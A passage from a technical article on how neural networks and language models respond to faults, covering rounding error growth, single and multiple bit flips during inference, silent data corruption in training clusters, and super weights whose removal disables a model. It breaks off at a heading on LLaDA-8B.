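- *C* is the limit on the value a faulty neuron can send. For neurons that crash it is 1, the largest output that can go missing.
- *K* is the steepest slope of the activation function, which is 1/4 for the standard sigmoid. It enters once for every later layer.
- *N*_m − *f*_m is the number of working neurons in a later layer *m*. They compute correctly, but from wrong inputs, so they pass the error on.
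- *w*_m is the largest weight into layer *m*, and *w*_out is the largest weight from the last layer to the output.

The network tolerates the faults if *Fep* is smaller than *ε* − *ε′*, where *ε* is the permitted error and *ε′* is the error of the intact network. With a single layer and only crashes, this condition reduces to the bound given earlier.

If one neuron crashes in the first layer of a network with three layers of 100 neurons and no weight above 0.5, each of the two later layers multiplies the error bound by 1/4 × 100 × 0.5 = 12.5. The bound on the change in the output is then 12.5² × 0.5, or about 78. But the output cannot change by more than 50, because each of the 100 neurons in the last layer can change by at most 1 and its weight is at most 0.5. The bound is correct but useless here, and with 32 such layers it would be about 5 × 10³³.

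The bound is this high because it assumes extremes that rarely occur together: every weight on the error's path is the largest in its layer, all the contributions add up instead of cancelling, and every neuron stays on the steepest part of its activation function. Suppose instead that the weights have random signs and are typically a quarter of the maximum. The errors from 100 neurons then partly cancel, and their sum grows with √100 = 10 instead of 100. The typical gain is at most 1/4 × 10 × 0.125, or about 0.3, so the layer would normally shrink an error that it could multiply by 12.5 in the worst case.

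Worst-case bounds are still appropriate when an attacker chooses which neuron to break. For random faults, they mainly show which properties of a network matter: its depth, the size of its weights and the slope of its activation function.

### Rounding errors in every layer

Even hardware that works perfectly makes small errors, because it rounds its results. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) gives the relative size of one rounding error as up to 0.39% in BF16, a common 16-bit format, and 0.049% in FP16, which stores more digits but covers a smaller range. If every layer has a gain of 1 and adds one such error, the total after 32 layers is at most 12.5% in BF16 and 1.6% in FP16. If the errors point in random directions, the totals are about 2.2% and 0.3%.

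Baek (2026), in *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, derives a bound for transformers that allows for other gains:

relative error of the output ≤ *u* × the sum over layers *l* of [ (*M*_l / |*x*_L|) × the product over later layers *k* of (1 + *ρ*_k) ]

Here *u* is the size of one rounding error, and *M*_l measures how much rounding error layer *l* itself produces in attention, normalisation and its other operations. |*x*_L| is the size of the final hidden state, and *ρ*_k is the largest gain of the part that layer *k* adds to the stream. The residual rule gives the factor 1 + *ρ*_k when the layer's response points in the same direction as the error, so this too is a worst case.

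Baek compared an estimate based on this formula with the actual difference between 16-bit and 32-bit runs of GPT-2. The average correlation was 0.37, and it fell to 0.21 without the product over later layers. Including the product improved the prediction in 17 of 18 runs, which supports the idea that later layers help determine how much an early error matters. But the estimate still leaves most of the variation unexplained, perhaps partly because Baek replaced the exact quantities with approximations that require little computation.

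An alternative is to measure the amplification directly. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) runs a model twice, the second time with its inputs changed by about one rounding error. The differences between the runs show how much rounding error to expect at each point in the network, so a larger discrepancy suggests a software bug.

In *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026) tracked the errors of BF16 arithmetic through five models of 8 to 32 billion parameters. The BF16 runs processed the same tokens as 32-bit reference runs, so differences in the generated text could not add to the error. The mean squared error grew exponentially with depth, faster than if each layer only added its own rounding error. However, this is the absolute error, which would also grow exponentially if the residual stream did and the error stayed a constant fraction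 of it.

Most of this error does not affect the answer. On medical exam questions, Zhu and colleagues found that the chosen option seldom changed until the final error passed a threshold, then changed much more often. For individual tokens, *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* reports that the margin between the two highest logits differed by orders of magnitude between cases where BF16 and FP16 chose different tokens and cases where they agreed. The size of the error did not distinguish these cases.

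An error can change some of a model's answers without lowering its overall accuracy. When a version of Qwen3-14B with weights compressed to 4 bits ran in 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic, 5.8% of its answers changed, but its accuracy went from 81.0% to 81.8%. Many of the changed answers that Zhu and colleagues inspected, especially at higher precision, were to questions where the model's written reasoning went back and forth between options.

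### Flat stretches and jumps

The first-order rule implies that halving an error halves its effect. On a real computer, this fails when the error is smaller than the gap between neighbouring numbers that the number format can represent. Islam and colleagues studied errors of this size by moving a prompt's embedding in tiny steps along a sensitive direction and recording the final hidden state. They used 32-bit arithmetic and two sets of prompts, one of general-knowledge questions and one of harmful requests. They ran 100 prompts from each set through Llama-3.1-8B and 10 through GPT-OSS-20B.

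Across all steps, the change in the hidden state divided by the length of the step had a median of exactly zero for both models and both sets, while its mean ranged from 2.6 × 10⁵ to 8.8 × 10⁶. Yet the hidden state barely moved. It drifted at most 0.0146 from its starting point for Llama on the general-knowledge questions, and at most 0.00034 in the other three combinations of model and set.

Rounding explains both the zeros and the huge ratios. Near 0.01, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ apart, so adding 10⁻¹⁰ to such a number changes nothing, because the result rounds back to the original. If this happens to every number in the embedding, the network receives the same input and produces the same output. As the push gets longer, one of the numbers eventually passes the halfway point and rounds to its neighbour instead. Later layers then work with slightly different values,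 some of which also round the other way, and the output jumps.

The size of the jump depends on the number format and on rounding in later layers, not on the size of the step. If a step of 10⁻¹² makes the output jump by 10⁻⁵, the ratio of jump to step is 10⁷. If the output doesn't change for the other 99 of 100 steps, the median ratio is zero and the mean is 10⁵. A smaller step would give a larger ratio for the same jump.

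Islam and colleagues distinguish three regimes according to the size of the push:

1. In the constant regime, the push disappears in rounding and the output is identical to the last bit. For "The capital of France is", this regime ended at an average push of about 9 × 10⁻¹¹.
2. In the chaotic regime, rounding errors dominate. Pushes of 10⁻¹⁰ grew about equally in all the directions tested, although the gains predicted by the Jacobian differed enormously.
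3. In the signal-dominated regime, the push outweighs the rounding errors. At a size of 0.1, the most sensitive directions again produced the largest changes, as the Jacobian predicts.

With BF16 the transitions occurred at larger pushes, and with 64-bit numbers at much smaller ones.

The ratios in the millions therefore do not measure how much a larger error would grow. Islam and colleagues showed this by adding tiny random noise to the input and averaging over many runs, which cancels much of the rounding error. A single run gave an estimated gain of over 900 in the most sensitive direction, but with 100 runs the estimate settled near 600, close to the 615 calculated from the Jacobian. The flat stretches arise because the disturbance vanishes in rounding, so they are not evidence that the network corrects errors. Activation plateaus would be such evidence, but they would have to be far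 wider.

Jumps this small can change the output only when two tokens are almost tied. Islam and colleagues built an input whose top two logits were nearly equal, then varied it by up to 10⁻⁸ in two directions at once. On the resulting grid, 15% to 16% of neighbouring points had different top tokens, and the areas where each token ranked first were split into roughly 800 separate regions. This happened even when one of the two directions was the least sensitive one.

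On the ordinary prompts, the average margin between the top two logits ranged from 0.54 to 0.98. In three of the four combinations of model and prompt set, the smallest margin during the sweep matched the average to four decimal places, so the top token was never close to changing. Islam and colleagues nevertheless suggest that numerical instability explains failure rates of 23% to 31% reported for systems of several cooperating models. None of their experiments tests this, and the large margins make it doubtful that rounding within a single pass is the main cause, although a long text has many points where a near tie could occur.

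### Is "chaos" the right word?

A chaotic system follows fixed rules and stays within a limited region, but it never settles into a repeating cycle, and tiny differences between two starting points grow exponentially on average. The definition describes the system's long-run behavior.

A forward pass does not fit this description. It stops after a fixed number of layers, and each layer applies a different function. Farid points out that notions that depend on endless repetition therefore do not carry over directly. In exact arithmetic, the gain for a given model and input also has a finite maximum, such as 615, so a small enough error always has a small effect. Jaca and colleagues measured growth followed by a plateau and then shrinkage, rather than steady exponential growth. It would be more accurate to call the sensitive directions "ill-conditioned", the standard term in numerical analysis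 for a calculation that greatly magnifies small errors in its input.

Text generation is a better candidate, since it runs the same network repeatedly. Jaca and colleagues slightly disturbed the embeddings of a prompt and let the model generate text, always choosing the most probable token. In about 90% of the comparisons, the disturbed and undisturbed runs began with identical tokens, and the distance between their hidden states sometimes shrank. Eventually one token differed, and the texts then diverged quickly.

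Small differences have a strong effect, but it appears as a jump instead of smooth exponential growth. Exponential curves generally fitted the distances poorly, and Jaca and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot robustly estimate the Lyapunov exponent because tokens are discrete. When they limited attention to a moderate number of recent tokens, the disturbed prompt could drop out of range before any token changed, and then the texts never separated.

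Language-model generation can be chaotic in the strict sense when it is modified to feed back a continuous vector instead of a chosen token. In *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, Jones (2026) fed back the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their predicted probabilities. The prompt stayed fixed and each new vector replaced the last, so every step applied the same smooth function. The loop either settled into repeating text or had a positive Lyapunov exponent, depending on the temperature, which controls how evenly the probabilities are spread, and on a constant vector added inside the network. In a sample of the chaotic cases from one model, 74% were still chaotic after 100,000 steps.

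Jones then changed only how the computer grouped requests into batches, which alters the rounding errors. This changed the text of 173 out of 192 chaotic loops but only 7 out of 192 repeating ones. In the same network, a rounding error can therefore grow until it changes the text or die out, depending on the state of the loop.

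## What happens when a single bit flips in a running language model?

A flipped bit can put an error of almost any size into a single number, whereas rounding puts a tiny error into nearly every number a network computes. Most research on random flips concerns soft errors, which are temporary hardware faults that leave the chip undamaged. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, trace them to cosmic radiation, shrinking transistors and low operating voltages.

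A soft error can affect data stored in main memory or in the chip's caches and registers, or the circuits that do the arithmetic. Error-correcting codes offer only partial protection. The usual ones detect two wrong bits in a stored word but cannot repair them, can miss three or more, and do not cover calculations or unprotected connections (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026, *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*).

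### What one bit is worth

The float16 format uses one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. For ordinary numbers, the value is

(−1)^sign × 2^(E − 15) × (1 + F/1024)

where *E* and *F* are the exponent and fraction bits read as whole numbers. For 0.5, *E* is 14 (01110 in binary) and *F* is 0. A single flip then gives one of these results, among others:

| Bit that flips | 0.5 becomes |
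|---|---|
| Last fraction bit | about 0.5005 |
| First fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Last exponent bit | 1 |
| Second exponent bit | about 0.002 |
| First exponent bit | 32,768 |

*TrainSDC* gives the general rule that flipping exponent bit *j*, counted from 0 at the low end, multiplies the number by 2^(2^j) if the bit was 0 and divides it by the same factor if the bit was 1. For the top exponent bit of float16, the factor is 2¹⁶ = 65,536. This bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2 in size, so flipping it always makes such numbers larger. If the number's size is between 1 and 2, the result is infinity or "not a number" (NaN), because *E* becomes 31, which the format reserves for those values.

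If a flip produces the value 32,768 in a residual stream of 3,072 values that are each about 1 in size, the error vector is about 590 times as long as the correct vector, and normalisation shrinks the correct signal to less than 0.2% of its usual strength. A flip in the last fraction bit only moves a number to an adjacent value in the format, a change comparable to an ordinary rounding error.

### One flip per run

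Huang and colleagues ran the most detailed study of single flips. Their three main models were Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, deepseek-llm-7b-chat and gemma-7b, which have 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters and ran in float16. They tested the models on 13 tasks, of which seven were multiple-choice reasoning, two multilingual, two mathematics and two programming. In each trial they flipped one bit at a random place in the network, either in an activation just after the model computed it or in a weight just before the model used it. They ran ten trials per question and always took the model's most probable token, so only a fault could change the output for a given input.

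They also flipped bits at three different stages. During prefill, the model processes the prompt and fills the key-value cache. At the first-token stage, it processes the last token of the prompt and produces the first token of its answer. During decoding, it produces the rest of the answer. For flips during decoding, they chose one pass at random. The table gives the three models' average accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and HumanEval, a programming test.

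| Moment of the flip | BoolQ, activation | BoolQ, weight | HumanEval, activation | HumanEval, weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flip | 83.71% | 83.71% | 42.43% | 42.43% |
| Prefill | 82.81% | 82.05% | 40.18% | 38.23% |
| First token | 79.47% | 83.12% | 38.48% | 37.43% |
| Decoding | 83.71% | 83.71% | 41.99% | 41.85% |

Among the multiple-choice tasks, BoolQ had the largest average loss, 4.25 percentage points, from activation flips at the first token. Among the generative tasks, HumanEval had the largest, 5.01 points, from weight flips at the same stage. Some models lost more than the average, including Phi on BoolQ (4.65 points) and Gemma on HumanEval (5.31 points).

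Flips during decoding did no harm on BoolQ because the first token had already given the answer. Their effect on HumanEval was small partly because Huang and colleagues allowed up to 512 tokens per answer, so when programs were shorter, some flips came after the program was complete.

An average loss of a few points can come from a small share of very harmful flips. When Huang and colleagues chose which bit to flip during prefill, flipping the top exponent bit of an activation reduced Phi's accuracy on BoolQ from 84.00% to 62.79%. With any other bit, accuracy stayed at 80.46% or above. If all 16 bits are equally likely to flip, a loss of 21 points for one of them adds 1.3 points to the average loss. Phi's average loss from random activation flips at this stage was 1.29 points, so the top exponent bit could account for practically all of it. The figures for single bits are noisy, though, since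 one of them was 92.89%, well above the intact model's score. An attacker who can choose which bits to flip can do severe damage with very few flips.

Sun and colleagues ran over 13 million fault injections on another set of models and tasks. Like Rubey and colleagues, they flipped two bits when the fault was in a weight. Scores fell by 2.28% of their fault-free value on average and by 13.09% at most. They also found that the quality of generated text could deteriorate considerably even where accuracy suggested little damage.

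### Early blocks, late blocks and the down-projection

Huang and colleagues tested where a flip does most harm by moving the fault from block to block at the first-token stage, keeping the type of component and the bit fixed. Accuracy was stable when the fault was in the early and middle blocks, and fell when it was in the last three or four. On ARC, a set of school science questions, Phi scored between 81.26% and 82.21% with a flip in any of the first 29 blocks, and between 80.16% and 80.39% with a flip in the last three. The intact model scored 85.20%, so flips in the first 29 blocks lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points, and flips in the last three lowered it by about 5.

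Huang and colleagues attribute the stability to self-correction. In their account, non-linear functions and residual connections bring corrupted activations back towards normal, and a fault near the end of the network leaves too few layers for this to happen. Accuracy alone cannot establish this, because it would be the same if the error stayed in the residual stream at full size but rarely changed which answer ranked first.

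For the same reason, the result does not contradict Zhu and colleagues' finding that rounding errors grow exponentially from the first layers, and both could hold for the same model and prompt. Zhu and colleagues measured the squared error in the hidden state, whereas Huang and colleagues counted right answers, which can stay the same while the error grows. The disturbances also differ, because rounding affects almost every value in every layer, while most single flips change one value by a moderate amount or hardly at all.

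Within the last block, bit flips did the most harm in the output of the down-projection. An MLP first expands the residual stream's vector into a much wider one (from 3,072 to 16,384 numbers in Phi), and the down-projection is the matrix that then compresses the result back to the stream's width. Flips in its output lowered accuracy on BoolQ by 7 to 10 points, to 76.78% for Phi, 72.13% for DeepSeek and 74.58% for Gemma. Among all the parts tested, flips in the output of the expanding matrix did the least harm.

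Huang and colleagues suggest that dimension explains the result: expansion dilutes a disturbance by spreading it over many numbers, while compression concentrates it in a few. This is plausible, but the experiment does not separate the effect of a matrix's shape from that of its position. The down-projection's output goes straight into the residual stream, and in the last block only the final normalisation and the unembedding follow, whereas an error in the expanded vector still has to pass through the rest of the MLP. Injecting the fault into the down-projections of earlier blocks, and comparing them with other matrices there, would help distinguish the two explanations.

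### Number formats and mixtures of experts

Huang and colleagues rank integers as the most resilient format, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, so a flip can change it by at most half its range. Bfloat16 has eight exponent bits, compared with float16's five, and flipping the top one turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Float32 also has eight exponent bits, but they make up a quarter of its bits, compared with half of bfloat16's, so a random flip hits them less often.

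Phi-3.5-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 41.9 billion parameters. Each of its MLP layers consists of several alternative networks, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. Activation flips did about as much harm as in the ordinary Phi model. Weight flips did less: during prefill they lowered the ARC score by 0.66 points, compared with 1.38 for the ordinary model. Only 20% to 30% of the experts were active on these tasks, so many flips hit weights that the model did not use. A flip in the router can do great damage by sending a token to the wrong experts, but the router has less than 0.1% of the parameters.

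Sun and colleagues reached a different conclusion for multiple-choice questions, where their mixture-of-experts model was more vulnerable than its ordinary counterpart. They suggest that faults changed which experts the model selected. On generative tasks, the mixture-of-experts model was more reliable. The two studies used different models and different numbers of flips per weight, so it is unclear whether the architecture itself helps.

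Flipping two bits does slightly more damage than flipping one. When Huang and colleagues flipped two random bits in the same weight of Phi, its average accuracy over all 13 tasks was 61.92%, compared with 63.97% for a single flip. This is consistent with the damage depending mainly on whether a flip hits a high exponent bit, since a second flip adds another chance of hitting one.

### From one token to the next

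Besides spreading through the layers of one pass, an error can spread to later passes through the text the model writes. Suppose a model is working out 12 × 4 + 5 and a fault makes it write 46 instead of 48. Even if the fault is gone by the next pass, the 46 is now part of the input, so the model can compute every later pass correctly and still arrive at 51 instead of 53.

An activation flip that leaves the current token unchanged can persist only in the keys and values that the model caches. In attention, keys determine how much later tokens attend to a position, and values are what those tokens take from it. A flipped weight is used in every pass, so it can change the text at any token, while an activation flip has only one chance to change its own token. If that chance were 0.1% per token for both and independent each time, the probability that a flipped weight would change at least one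 token in a 500-token answer would be 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%.

The effect of a fault also depends on when it occurs. Huang and colleagues injected faults into Phi at decoding steps 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 64, on HumanEval and the mathematics test GSM8K. The model was less likely to recover from early faults, probably because early tokens set up the problem and later ones elaborate on it. They then injected 100 faults at every fourth step of a single GSM8K problem. At most steps nearly all answers remained correct, but at two, accuracy fell by up to 10%. Huang and colleagues suspect that such steps produce tokens the reasoning depends on, such as the numbers in a calculation, but they did not test this systematically.

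Models can also recover from corrupted tokens as they generate more text. Sun and colleagues found that this made models more reliable on reasoning tasks when they wrote out intermediate steps. Longer answers therefore create more opportunities both for a fault to do harm and for the model to correct a mistake. Beam search, which keeps several candidate texts instead of committing to one token at a time, also helped against faults in activations, because the model could switch to a candidate without the corrupted token.

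Flips in the key-value cache did surprisingly little damage, considering that every later pass reads it. They lowered ARC scores by between 0.23 points for DeepSeek and 0.78 for Phi, less than flips in weights did. A wrong cache entry affects only what later tokens take from one position in one layer, whereas a wrong weight affects every position. Keys and values were about equally sensitive, but sensitivity varied by layer. For reasons nobody has yet explained, Phi scored 82.50% with flips in the cache of layer 8 but 73.33% with flips in that of layer 9.

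### Many flips at once

Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, studied the errors that appear in a model's text when many bits flip. They flipped each bit in a model's weights with a fixed probability, ranging from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁴ across experiments, and tested the damaged models on competition mathematics (AIME 2024) and programming problems. In a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, a rate of 10⁻¹² means 0.1 flips on average, 10⁻⁹ means about 110 and 10⁻⁷ about 11,000. For comparison, they cite typical rates of 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹¹ for data-centre memory with error correction and 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁸ for on-chip memory.

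They sorted the corrupted answers into four types:

- **Logical corruption:** the text is coherent, but the reasoning contradicts itself, goes in circles or contains a wrong step.
- **Language drift:** the grammar holds, but the text mixes languages, such as English and Chinese.
- **Premature termination:** the model stops before finishing its reasoning.
- **Token corruption:** the output is a string of malformed or repeated tokens.

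On the mathematics problems, logical corruption dominated at the lowest rates, language drift and premature termination appeared at intermediate rates, and token corruption dominated at high rates. The shift was more abrupt on the programming problems, where logical corruption dominated up to a rate of 10⁻⁹ and all corrupted outputs above that rate showed token corruption.

The word "hallucination" normally means fluent text that is false or unsupported, which fits the first type much better than the last. Results at the lowest rates also need care, because with 0.1 expected flips, about nine runs in ten would have no fault, and some of the "logical corruption" may be mistakes these models make on hard problems anyway. Language drift has independent support, since Huang and colleagues saw DeepSeek switch from English to Chinese after single faults.

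Wen and colleagues also confined the flips to one kind of component at a time. Performance fell earliest when the flips were in the attention layers and MLPs, later when they were in the unembedding matrix, and last when they were in the embedding table. At a fixed rate per bit, larger components receive more flips, and the MLPs held over 60% of the parameters in most cases. The embedding table is also less vulnerable because the model reads a row only when the corresponding token occurs, so damage to other rows has no effect.

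### Silent corruption during training

Training can make a temporary fault permanent because it changes the model's weights, which stay fixed when the model is in use. Each training step begins with a forward pass, which yields the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted some text. A backward pass then computes the gradient, which shows how to change each weight to reduce the loss, and an update changes the weights accordingly. An error anywhere in this process can corrupt the weights without triggering a warning.

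Altenbernd and colleagues flipped bits in the inputs of matrix multiplications while training models of 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters in bfloat16. Only flips in exponent bits had a measurable effect. Faults in the forward pass hardly affected the final loss, but faults in the backward pass could do lasting damage. They then targeted the two backward operations where faults had done the most harm, injecting one fault per 100 steps on average, each lasting one to five steps. After 10,000 steps, the smallest model's loss was 3.61 instead of 3.50. Across the models, the faulty runs had fallen 3,000 to 4,000 steps behind, or 30 to 40 steps per fault. Recomputing suspicious steps brought the loss back to normal.

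The backward pass is more fragile partly because gradients are very small. According to *TrainSDC*, small numbers have more zeros among their high exponent bits, and flipping a zero to a one makes the number larger. In bfloat16, for example, the exponent bits are 01111110 for 0.5 and 01100100 for 2⁻²⁷. Flipping the fourth exponent bit from the left divides 0.5 by 65,536 but multiplies 2⁻²⁷ by the same factor.

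Training programs usually limit the damage by clipping the gradient. If it is longer than some threshold, they multiply it by the threshold divided by its length. Altenbernd and colleagues found that this fails when a fault makes the length infinite, because the factor becomes zero and the step loses its entire gradient. In a job that combines gradients from thousands of processors, one fault could waste the work of all of them on that step.

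*TrainSDC* reports that faults in the forward pass can also do lasting damage, but its faults were far denser, with four bits flipped in each of 100,000 values at 1% of the steps. Faults in the MLPs and in attention's values made the loss jump, but later clean steps largely undid the effect. Faults in the queries and keys, the vectors that attention compares with each other, barely moved the loss at first, so an engineer watching only the loss would be most likely to miss them, yet they left the largest deviation at the end of training. The softmax keeps attention weights between 0 and 1, which limits the immediate error, but the model still attends to the wrong positions and training changes its parameters accordingly.

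Injected faults may differ from those of real hardware, so *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) examines training on 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they computed wrong results. It compares each with a healthy machine doing the same work. Even on the worst machine, the error in the gradient was at most 5.1% of the gradient's length. The pretraining loss was nearly identical to the healthy machine's, but the weights steadily drifted away from the healthy machine's weights. They drifted at similar speeds on most machines, although some machines made far more errors than others. This suggests that the faults only started the divergence and training itself amplified it.

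Most models fine-tuned on the faulty machines were about as accurate as those from the healthy one. The one severe failure was on CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension task, where the loss on one machine rose sharply near the end of training and the finished model scored 0% instead of 90.79%. On other machines the loss rose sharply in the middle of the run, and the model had time to recover.

The best evidence on frequency comes from ByteDance's training clusters. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 confirmed incidents on 13 faulty GPUs over 35 million monitored GPU-hours. Only three of the incidents had appeared as training failures. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs, which is close to the one every week or two that Google reported while training its Gemini models. ByteDance's rate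 is a minimum because the monitoring did not cover every operation, and it fell as engineers removed the faulty GPUs.

All 18 incidents were reproducible on the same GPU, so they came from lasting defects rather than soft errors. The defects still caused errors only occasionally. When Lei and colleagues repeated one faulty matrix multiplication 920,000 times, the GPU usually returned the correct result for the affected value, −8.58 × 10²⁰, but in rare cases it returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. One of the defects was in memory, where a single bit changed between the forward and backward passes and the error-correcting code did not catch it.

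Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, examined 23 defective GPUs from the same company. About 40% of the defects appeared only around a year after installation, which suggests ageing. Many of these defects depended on the operation and the numbers involved, and standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. When engineers restarted one affected job ten times from the same saved state, the loss rose sharply in at least six runs, at different steps, while other runs proceeded normally.

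Zheng and colleagues also compared the internal values of runs on defective GPUs with those of healthy runs, and found that the first wrong value appeared well before the loss began to differ. In a separate test on working hardware, they altered a tenth of the values by up to 10%, and the loss initially changed by less than 5%. Closer inspection had a drawback, because recording more of the intermediate values made the errors less frequent on two of the defective GPUs.

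## Can one faulty weight disable a whole network?

In several widely used language models, one faulty weight can disable the whole network. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, set one of Llama-7B's about 7 billion weights to zero. The model's average accuracy on seven standard tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and it wrote gibberish. When they instead zeroed 7,000 other unusually large weights, some of them larger than this one, average accuracy fell by less than a point. Most of the models they examined have between one and three of these critical weights, which they call super weights.

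### Massive activations

A super weight matters largely because it helps create an enormous activation. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a typical value in the residual stream of Llama-2 7B has a magnitude of about 0.2, while up to four values per text are in the hundreds or thousands. These massive activations occur only in the same two of the stream's 4,096 channels (a channel is one position in the vector), at the first token and the first full stop or line break. Their size varies little between texts. Over 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141.

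Setting these few massive activations to zero in the layer where they first appear made perplexity infinite and reduced accuracy from 69.0% to 36.8%, no better than guessing. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm, and neither did setting the massive ones to their averages, which left perplexity on Wikipedia text at 5.47. The model therefore depends on these values being present, although they carry almost no information about the text. They act as a bias, a constant the network adds whatever the input.

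This is an extreme case of the difference between zero and mean ablation. For the largest activation, zeroing produces an average squared error about 330 times as large as substituting the mean does.

### From one weight to every later layer

In Llama models, an MLP expands its input with two matrices, multiplies the two results element by element, and passes the resulting values through the down-projection. Each output is a weighted sum of these values. At the first token, one value in an early layer is unusually large, and the super weight that multiplies it is also large, so their product dominates the sum. In Llama-2 7B, the super weight contributes to channel 2,533, one of the two channels in which Sun, Chen and colleagues had found massive activations.

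Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain why so few tokens are affected. In the channels concerned, the MLP's output is approximately

*λ* (*s* · *h*)²

where *h* is the token's normalised vector, *s* is a fixed direction and *λ* is a very large constant. The square comes from multiplying two expansions of the same input. Only a vector that points closely along *s* produces an enormous output, and few tokens have one.

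The residual stream then carries the value forward. The values that middle layers add to these channels are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the massive activation stays nearly constant until one or a few late layers cancel it by adding a value of similar size and opposite sign.

Before attention uses a token's vector, normalisation divides it by its root mean square. In Llama-2 7B, the first token's vector has two massive values, about 2,557 and −1,507, which give it a root mean square of about 46. After division, these values become 55 and −32, while a typical value shrinks to 0.004. The next layer therefore receives almost the same vector for every text.

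*Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traces what attention does with this vector. The key computed from it closely matches the queries of ordinary tokens, so they direct much of their attention to the token that carries it, which researchers call an attention sink. The sink's value vector is close to zero. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to contribute must still attend somewhere. By attending to the sink, it adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

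### Setting the weight to zero

Zeroing the super weight should disrupt this arrangement in five steps:

1. The early MLP no longer produces most of the massive activation. In Llama-7B, it shrinks by 75%.
2. The residual stream carries the smaller value forward, and the middle layers add too little to make up the difference.
3. Normalisation gives later layers a different vector at the first token from the constant one they normally receive.
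4. The token's key no longer matches the queries as well. Heads that would have added almost nothing now attend to other tokens and add unwanted information to the stream.
5. The errors accumulate over the remaining layers, and the model falls back on common function words and punctuation.

Yu and colleagues measured the first and last steps. For "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. The steps in between follow from how attention normally uses the activation, but the researchers did not test those steps separately.

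Restoring the massive activation while leaving the super weight at zero brought back only about 42% of the lost accuracy, and perplexity stayed at 721. The super weight also contributes to the same channel at every other token, which may account for much of the remaining damage.

### When perplexity and accuracy disagree

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the experiment in five models, using the positions that Yu and colleagues had published. ARC-Easy, part of the ARC science test, has four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%.

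| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

Perplexity rose by a factor of 3,663 in OLMo-1B and about 4,400 in OLMo-7B. Yet OLMo-7B kept roughly three quarters of its above-chance accuracy on ARC-Easy, while OLMo-1B lost nearly all of its own.

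The two measures can give different results because perplexity depends on the probability of each token in a text, while the ARC-Easy score depends only on which of four answers has the lowest perplexity. A 4,400-fold rise in perplexity adds 8.4 to the average negative log-probability per token. Suppose this average was 2 for the right answer and 3 for the best wrong one. If the fault adds 8.4 to both, they become 10.4 and 11.4. The model would almost never write either answer, but it would still rank the right one first.

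Subramanian and colleagues attribute OLMo-7B's smaller loss of accuracy to its larger capacity. This can't be the whole explanation, since Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B are about as large and their accuracy fell to chance. Some of the mechanism may have survived in OLMo-7B, because the replication zeroed only two of the four super weights that Yu and colleagues list for it.

### Size is a poor guide

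Subramanian and colleagues had no published super-weight positions for five other models, so they zeroed the two largest down-projection weights in each. Neither perplexity nor accuracy changed measurably. They conclude that the super-weight effect is not universal, but the experiment mainly shows that size is a poor way to find super weights. The largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the five, were bigger than those in OLMo-1B.

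A weight contributes its value times the activation it multiplies. A weight of 1.2 with an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.12, while a weight of 0.8 with an activation of 500 contributes 400. El Mhamdi and Guerraoui's bound for a single layer depends only on the largest weight because it assumes that neuron outputs lie between 0 and 1, but the expanded values in a transformer's MLP have no such limit.

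To find a critical weight, Yu and colleagues run one prompt through the model and look for a layer where both the input and the output of the down-projection contain an extreme value. The position of the extreme input gives the weight's column, and that of the extreme output gives its row. They then remove the weight and repeat the search until the massive activations are largely gone. One prompt seems to be enough, since Subramanian and colleagues found that the same nine weight positions in OLMo-1B produced the largest spikes in all of 1,000 text samples.

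Some models may really have no such weak point. In *House of Cards*, Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) zeroed the five rows of the expanding matrices that contribute most to massive activations. Average accuracy fell from 73.0% to 39.4% in Llama-3-8B and from 81.3% to 38.1% in Llama-3.1-405B, so the larger model was no better protected. Gemma-2 models lost almost nothing, even when Oh and colleagues zeroed both of the layer's expanding matrices. These models normalise the output of every attention layer and MLP before adding it to the residual stream, and they showed no attention sinks. The absence of an effect in Gemma-2-9B, one of the five further models, may therefore be genuine, but that is harder to believe of the three Llama models in the group.

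### One channel in LLaDA-8B

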